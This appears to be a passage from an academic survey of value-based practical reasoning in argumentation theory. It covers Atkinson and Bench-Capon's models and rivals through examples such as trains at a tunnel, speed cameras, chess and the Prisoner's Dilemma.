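A selfish train puts its own interests before even the other's important interests. If the eastbound train is also prudent, it ranks its own safety first, then its own progress, the other's safety and the other's progress. It first argues for moving, as part of *j*₂, because entering the tunnel promotes progress. Question 17 provides the objection that the westbound train may not stay still. This objection succeeds because the eastbound train expects the other to be selfish and want to move. It then considers *j*₃, which also promotes its progress, but question 9 provides the objection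 that a crash demotes its safety. That leaves staying still, which cannot harm it whatever the other train does.

The westbound train reasons in the same way, so neither moves. The deadlock lasts until one train becomes reckless enough to rank progress above safety, and if both do so at once, they crash. Each train stays still to guard against the worst case, in which both move. If one could be sure that the other would stay, it would have a safe argument for moving, but the other could reason likewise, so predicting each other's choices doesn't settle which train should move.

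Moral trains, in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's sense, give each value the same rank whichever train it affects. They put both trains' safety first, followed by both trains' progress. The eastbound train has a further objection to *j*₃, that a crash would demote the westbound train's safety. This objection succeeds for a moral train but fails for a selfish one, which ranks its own progress above the other's safety. Even a train that cares nothing for its own safety will stay still if it cares about the other's, so recklessness no longer breaks the deadlock, and moral trains need a social law more than selfish ones do.

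The law that Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider applies in three states. If both trains are waiting, the eastbound train must not move. If either train is in the tunnel and the other is waiting, the waiting train must not move. A crash can happen only from these three states, so obeying the law prevents crashes. The law does not guarantee progress, because a train could stay in the tunnel forever without breaking it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that trains leave as soon as they can.

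With the law in place, the westbound train can argue for *j*₁, in which it enters the tunnel while the eastbound train waits. (The paper gives the resulting state as *q*₇, but its table of transitions gives *q*₆.) If someone asks question 17, the westbound train can answer that the law keeps the eastbound train where it is. The law favours the westbound train, but the eastbound train gains too, because it will get its turn without taking a risk. The eastbound train also has a selfish reason to obey, because moving when the other train is about to enter would mean a crash.

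### When agents would obey

The need for a law changes if a pedestrian takes the westbound train's place, because a collision would hurt only the pedestrian. If both agents are selfish, the pedestrian waits out of prudence and the train goes through, so they need no law to co-ordinate. If both are moral, the pedestrian still waits out of prudence, but the train also waits to avoid hurting the pedestrian, and they are deadlocked again.

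A law can settle whether the train or the pedestrian goes first, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that it should be the train. The pedestrian already has a reason to wait. If the law instead required a selfish train to wait, the train would have no other reason to do so and might disobey. A pedestrian who suspected this might not dare to cross. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that lawmakers should, where possible, reinforce what the agents already have reason to do.

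Atkinson and Bench-Capon draw on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between norms of co-ordination, from which everyone gains by complying, and norms that require individuals to give something up for the common good. Driving on an agreed side of the road is a norm of co-ordination, because drivers care more about being on the same side as everyone else than about which side it is. Self-interest is enough to make agents comply with such a norm, provided each expects the others to comply. Giving way at a pedestrian crossing is a norm of the second kind, since it leaves the driver slightly worse off for someone else's benefit. To comply with it, agents must care about one another or fear a penalty.

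The existing list of questions already covers penalties. If breaking the law demotes a value called honour, question 9 gives an objection to breaking it. If the offender is fined, question 2 gives another objection, because the action leads to a state with less money than the offender claimed. Neither objection deters an agent who ranks progress above both honour and money. Someone also has to detect the offence and impose the fine, which adds another agent to the model. An offender may hope that this agent will fail to act, and the other agents can no longer be sure that everyone will comply. This brings back the uncertainty that the law was supposed to remove.

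Designers could instead make it impossible to break the rules, as some electronic auctions do by not offering forbidden bids. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when a driver crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid an accident. Where neither penalties nor hard limits are practical, they recommend building agents that consider other agents' interests. In the tunnel example, this is enough to prevent a crash but not to decide who goes first.

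### Kock's objection to presumption

In the train example, objections usually eliminate an argument completely. Christian Kock (2007), in *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?*, argues that deliberation rarely works like this. He criticizes Walton's view that a proper argument shifts the burden of proof to the opponent, who must accept the conclusion for the time being or rebut the argument. Kock compares this to a switch that is either on or off. A proposal to act is not true or false, and Kock denies that anyone can infer it from a single good reason, even provisionally.

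Kock's example is the debate about whether a country should adopt the euro. One reason to adopt it is that travellers would no longer have to change money. This is true and relevant, and opponents need not deny it, but hardly anyone would adopt a currency for that reason alone. Many Britons thought the pound's value as a national symbol mattered more, though both reasons remain good after the decision.

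Walton's critical questions make the difficulty worse. Two of them are whether the agent has other goals and whether the action has other consequences. The answer is yes for almost any proposal, since most political actions at least cost money. If a yes were enough to defeat an argument, almost no argument for a proposal would survive. Kock also thinks public debate suffers when politicians refuse to admit that the other side has a point because they think they would then have to accept its conclusion. Kock wants a theory in which arguments have degrees of strength and the same argument may legitimately be stronger for one person than for another. For example, a frequent business traveller has more reason to care about changing money than someone who rarely goes abroad.

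Value orderings satisfy the demand that an argument's strength may vary between people. Kock describes each voter as judging the arguments from a personal hierarchy of values, an idea he takes from Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, whose work also inspired Bench-Capon's audiences. Kock answers the charge of relativism by allowing only the strength of value-based arguments about action to vary. A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) does much the same by requiring every audience to rank fact first.

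Ordering values also avoids the conclusion that no proposal survives. For an audience that ranks convenience above public money, the cost of introducing the euro does not defeat the argument from convenience. A defeated argument need not contain a mistake. Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish challenges to an argument's soundness from challenges to the desirability of the action, and only the second kind depends on how the audience ranks values. A voter can agree that the euro would make travel easier and still reject it to keep the pound. The reasoner collects arguments on every side before judging any of them, so putting an argument forward first gives it no advantage. Presumption remains only in the sense that a new argument can reopen the decision, which Kock has no reason to deny.

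However, an ordering of values cannot express degrees of strength. A voter might care more about national identity than about convenience, economic growth or European unity taken singly, but be willing to give up the pound for all three together. No ordering represents this voter. If identity ranks first, the argument for keeping the pound defeats each argument for giving it up, however many there are. If growth ranks above identity, growth alone is enough to justify giving up the pound.

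The same limitation affects the farmer, who chose to row the dog before the seeds because friendship broke a tie on progress. A VAF cannot add one reason to another, so friendship cannot break the tie there. The two arguments from progress defeat each other, and the argument from friendship loses to the argument for the seeds, which leaves two preferred extensions.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2016 work comes closer to what Kock wants by letting each agent give its most important value a weight of 1 and express the others as fractions of it. If the voter gives identity 1, growth 0.5, unity 0.4 and convenience 0.3, the last three add up to 1.2 and together outweigh identity. Kock distrusts the word "weight" because it suggests an objective measurement, but these weights are the agent's own, and a critic can ask whether any of them is too high or too low. However, the voter has to supply numbers,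 which requires much more than saying which value comes first.

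## Limits, extensions and rival models

In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon name two limits of their 2007 model. A goal can only be a basic fact that the action changes, which restricts the goals the model can express. The reasoner also considers only the state that immediately follows the action. The farmer managed without looking ahead only because the value order already reflected the later consequences of his actions.

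### Looking further ahead

Their example is a chess player who can force a draw at once by repeating moves. A safe move loses only time, since the draw is still available if the opponent replies correctly. An adventurous move gives up the draw, and the result then depends on who plays better.

| Move | Immediate effects | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Saves time | A draw |
| Safe | Costs time | A win, which promotes satisfaction, or the same draw |
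| Adventurous | Promotes excitement, costs time | A win, which promotes satisfaction, or a loss, which demotes satisfaction and brings regret |

A player who considers only the next state has no reason to play the safe move, which wastes time and gains nothing. Looking one move further gives the player a reason, because the safe move makes a win possible without risking a loss. A player who cares more about satisfaction than time will therefore prefer the safe move to repeating moves. The adventurous move also makes a win possible, but the player may lose and regret having passed up the draw.

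To cover such cases, Atkinson and Bench-Capon add reasons based on maintaining a fact, ensuring it for the future, preventing it, enabling it or putting it at risk. They note that these reasons differ in strength, since a player may still escape a risk with a later move but can do nothing about a bad result that is already certain. They suggest using such differences to rank arguments that share a value, which a value ordering cannot do. The chess player needs such a ranking because the adventurous move both enables satisfaction and puts it at risk. But the choice also depends on how confident the player is of outplaying the opponent, which the model cannot represent.

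The formal definition of enabling is stricter than the chess example suggests. An action enables φ if φ is false before and after it and *X*φ holds in the new state, where *X* means "in the next state". If *X* refers to every possible next state, the safe move does not enable a win, because the opponent may reply correctly. Atkinson and colleagues later require only that the desirable thing "can be realised" from the new state, which fits the example.

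Enabling gives the farmer a positive argument, which he lacked before, for rowing back alone after taking the chicken across. The trip itself promotes nothing, but it enables him to take the dog or the seeds next. Later, when the dog and chicken are across and the seeds are not, looking one step further ahead does not help him choose which animal to bring back, because bringing back either would enable him to take the seeds next. He still needs the penalty for repeating a state.

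Looking ahead may also require knowing how long actions take. In *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) describe a traveller waiting for a train. Going to the buffet for a drink takes two units of time, and returning takes one more. They attach times to states and joint actions, so the traveller can argue that there is time for the buffet if the train is not due for three units. They also add arguments for actions that are necessary to reach a goal. For example, once in the buffet, the traveller should go back, because catching the train is otherwise impossible.

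### Goals defined by rules

To make goals more expressive, Atkinson and colleagues add three logic programs (sets of rules from which a computer can derive conclusions) to the transition diagram. *CProg* derives the next state from the current one and every agent's action. *GProg* derives goals from the basic facts, and *VProg* derives the values that those goals promote or demote.

For the farewell in London, *GProg* might contain a rule that two people meet if they are in the same place at the same time. A critic could accept every basic fact and still dispute that rule, so question 3, whether the action will bring about the goal, is no longer redundant. A sensible *VProg* would not count "the boat is on the far bank" as the goal that promotes the farmer's friendship with his dog. The programs state information that the diagram leaves implicit, so people can dispute one rule without rejecting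 the whole model.

Together with the look-ahead reasons, this gives nine kinds of goal:

| Goal | What the action does |
|---|---|
| Achievement | Brings about something desirable |
| Remedy | Ends something undesirable |
| Maintenance | Keeps something desirable that would otherwise cease |
| Avoidance | Stops something undesirable that would otherwise occur |
| Enabling | Makes something desirable possible later |
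| Risk | Makes something undesirable possible later (a reason against the action) |
| Assurance | Guarantees that something desirable will continue |
| Prevention | Guarantees that something undesirable will never occur |
| Performance | Is desirable in itself |

Atkinson and colleagues remark that goals of the first four kinds depend on the current state and the next one. Those two states are not quite enough for maintenance and avoidance, which also depend on where the other available actions would lead. For example, taking the chicken across first counts as saving the seeds only because the farmer would lose them if he crossed alone or with the dog.

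### Objections that preferences cannot override

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also divide the scheme into three premises: the current circumstances include *R*, the action is possible, and taking part in the joint action would promote *V*. The 2007 scheme required the reasoner to identify one complete current state, but the premises must now hold in every state the agent might be in, given what it knows. Someone catching a train can therefore ignore any uncertainty that doesn't affect the journey.

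An opponent can undermine the new argument by denying a premise, rebut it by giving a reason against the action or for a different one, or undercut it by accepting the premises but denying that they support the conclusion. An audience's preferences between values settle only rebuttals.

Morality can be treated differently from other concerns by making moral objections undercutters. A person can dismiss a moral objection by preferring money if respect for the moral law is one value among several, but has to defeat an undercutter with an argument, for instance that the moral rule does not apply to the case. Atkinson and Bench-Capon offer this as an option and admit that it may not always, or even ever, be desirable. For example, if a traffic rule were an undercutter, a driver who crossed to the wrong side of the road to avoid an accident could not justify crossing by ranking life first, and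 would need an argument for an exception.

### Speed cameras and the choices of Nature

In *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues apply the AATS+V to the question of how the British government should reduce road deaths. They extend the model in stages as people respond to a public consultation. In the first version, slower driving always reduces deaths. When critics dispute this, the modellers add Nature as a third agent alongside the government and motorists, and Nature's action determines whether slower driving saves lives. Further responses introduce the cost, the alternative of educating drivers, and the effect of cameras on privacy.

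At the start, many motorists speed, too many people die, and the government respects privacy. Apart from everyone doing nothing, there are five joint actions:

| Joint action | Government | Motorists | Nature | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *j*₁ | Installs cameras | Keep speeding | Does nothing | Budget | Freedom |
| *j*₂ | Installs cameras | Slow down | Reduces deaths | Life, compliance | Freedom |
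| *j*₃ | Installs cameras | Slow down | Does nothing | Compliance | Freedom |
| *j*₄ | Educates drivers | Slow down | Reduces deaths | Life, compliance | Budget |
| *j*₅ | Educates drivers | Keep speeding | Reduces deaths | Life | Budget |

*j*₁ helps the budget because motorists who keep speeding pay more in fines than the government expected. (In their 2021 chapter, Atkinson and Bench-Capon label the states that follow *j*₁ and *j*₃ inconsistently, but the joint actions and their effects are clear.)

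The argument that cameras would save lives relies on *j*₂. Question 17, about what other agents might do, leads to two objections: motorists may keep speeding, and slower driving may not reduce deaths. The model has no probabilities for weighing these objections, so the government consults evidence such as pilot studies and then makes an assumption. Suppose it assumes that motorists will slow down and that this will save lives, and ranks its values in the order budget, life, freedom, compliance. The cost rules out education, and the objection from freedom does not defeat the argument from life, so the government installs cameras. It would do nothing if it ranked freedom above life.

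Changing the assumption about motorists can change the reason for a policy without changing the policy. If the government keeps its original ranking but expects motorists to go on speeding, it still installs cameras, but now for the fines. The cameras make nobody safer, and education, which would save lives, still costs too much.

Atkinson and colleagues also claim that a government ranking freedom first, then budget, life and compliance, would educate drivers. By their own rules, that government would do nothing, because the objection from cost outranks the argument from life. It would educate drivers if life and budget swapped places in its ranking.

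Treating Nature as an agent lets people dispute a causal claim in the same way as a claim about motorists. But once the government adopts an assumption, it treats it as certain, even if the evidence makes it only slightly more likely than not. Education also looks safer than it may be. The modellers include a rule that education always works, so no joint action combines education with continued high deaths. Question 17 therefore produces no objection to education, and a sceptic would have to change the model to raise one.

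### Adding probabilities

In *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon relate their approach to expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent gives its values numerical weights and considers all the joint actions that include its own action together, rather than one at a time. If a government gave life a weight of 1 and freedom 0.5, and considered nothing else, cameras that reduced freedom would be worth installing only if they had more than an even chance of saving lives.

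They illustrate the method with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. They measure gains and losses from 1, the payoff a player can guarantee by defecting. The table shows a player's utilities for two sets of values:

| Values and action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
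|---|---|---|
| Own money only: cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Own money only: defect | 4 | 0 |
| Other's money at half weight: cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Other's money at half weight: defect | 3.5 | 0 |

A player who cares only about their own money should always defect. If they value the other player's money half as much as their own, and the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3.5*p*. Cooperating is then better when *p* is below two-thirds. If they also give a weight of 1 to guilt about exploiting a cooperator, defecting is worth only 2.5*p*, and cooperating is better whatever the other does.

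Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that agents no longer need to make assumptions about one another's preferences. This is clearly right when one action is better at every probability. In other cases the agent still has to judge whether *p* is above or below the threshold, and its best evidence may be what the other player seems to want. But a rough judgement is often enough, which is an improvement on the 2007 method, where the agent has to assume a particular choice.

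Standard game theory treats the payoffs as given. In this model, an adviser can argue that the player has left out a value or given one too much weight, and can work out how far a weight would have to change to alter the advice. Atkinson and Bench-Capon first tested the method on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers another a share of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Henrich and colleagues had found average offers between 26% and 58% in fifteen small-scale societies, with higher offers where people were used to cooperation or trade. In the model, emphasising generosity or the other player's contentment leads to equal offers, while valuing only one's own money leads to a low offer. These results fit the pattern, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights knowing Henrich's findings, so the test shows only that the method can reproduce them.

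### Desires, norms and plans

Belief-desire-intention accounts, such as the one Iyad Rahwan and Leila Amgoud published in 2006, describe in more detail where an agent's aims come from. As Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe it, the agent derives desires from its beliefs and other desires, then uses Dung's framework to find a consistent set of desires and plans for achieving them. The strength of an argument depends on the worth of the desires and the cost of the resources. The 2007 model has no rules for forming desires, no plans of several steps and no measure of cost, but it links each goal to a value, which can explain why the goal matters and why two audiences disagree about it. It also distinguishes actions from states. Bench-Capon and Atkinson complain that Rahwan and Amgoud represent both "interesting keynote speech" and "attend keynote speech" as the same kind of proposition.

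Oren's *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* keeps the AATS but replaces values with goals and norms. Its arguments support whole sequences of joint actions, and an agent prefers sequences that achieve its goals. An agent violates an obligation if it hasn't done what the obligation requires by the deadline, unless it has permission not to. Oren's model can represent the violation itself and a permission that cancels it, whereas in the 2007 model breaking a law matters only if it demotes a value or leads to a worse state.

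In Oren's example, an employee can go to work or visit her ill mother, and her boss can fire or keep her. The boss is obliged not to fire her but has permission to do so if she misses work. If she cares more about the visit than the job, the framework selects the outcome in which she visits her mother and keeps her job, because permission to fire her does not give the boss a reason to do it. Once Oren gives the boss the goal of keeping her only if the work gets done, she loses her job if she visits her mother.

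Oren merges everyone's preferences into one overall preference and looks for a sequence that all the agents favour. Oren acknowledges that this ignores how other agents' actions may force someone to settle for less. The 2007 model keeps each agent's value ordering separate, so it can represent two selfish trains that both wait at the tunnel.

In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022) also compare whole plans. They use a modal logic of what is true after given actions to check that a plan achieves the agent's goal and to find the values it promotes or demotes along the way. Each promoted value gives an argument for the plan, and each demoted value gives an argument against it.

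Luo and colleagues describe a robot with three routes to a pharmacy. The first crosses a neighbour's garden, which demotes privacy. The second respects privacy but crosses the road away from the crosswalk, which demotes safety. The third promotes both values but takes the robot through water, which is bad for its condition. The robot ranks safety first and privacy last, so it takes the third route. Luo and colleagues prove that arguments accepted together never support different plans, which the 2007 model does not guarantee. But they assume a single agent with one goal, whose actions always have the same result, so neither the tunnel nor the speed-camera problem would fit. Their model also provides no argument for a plan that promotes no value, even if it achieves the goal and harms nothing.

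### Whether a value is satisfied

In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) object that the AATS+V relates values to whole states, which leaves it unclear which facts make a transition promote or demote a value. They also object that it cannot express whether a value has reached a satisfactory level. For example, one beer may promote happiness, but eight will cause a hangover.

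The objection about whole states is correct as a reading of δ, but a modeller can derive the labels from particular facts. The speed-camera model, which Wyner helped to write, does this. One of its rules is that a transition promotes life if there were too many road deaths before it but not after it. *VProg* does the same more generally. The AATS+V allows such rules but does not require them.

The beer example is harder. If the states record how many beers someone has drunk, δ can label the first beer + for happiness and the eighth −. But if the pleasure comes from the drinking itself, the label comes from ε, which ignores the current state and so must give every beer the same label. Atkinson and Bench-Capon allow numerical labels, but these would measure only how much a beer adds to happiness. To represent how happy the drinker already is and how much happiness is enough, the model would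 also need a running level and a threshold for each value, which it lacks. Wyner and colleagues mention an extended version that distinguishes "maximisers" from "satisficers", but they consider it too complex.

Their own model adds thresholds to STRIPS, a standard formalism for planning. The agent sets a threshold for each value and scores each proposition against the values relevant to it. A proposition is acceptable if each score meets the threshold for that value, and the agent may perform only actions that introduce acceptable propositions. The model identifies which fact is unacceptable and defines what is good enough, but it rules out trade-offs between values. If "there are additional intrusions on privacy" scored too low on freedom, the government could not install speed cameras however many lives they would save, whereas with an AATS+V it could do so by ranking life above freedom.
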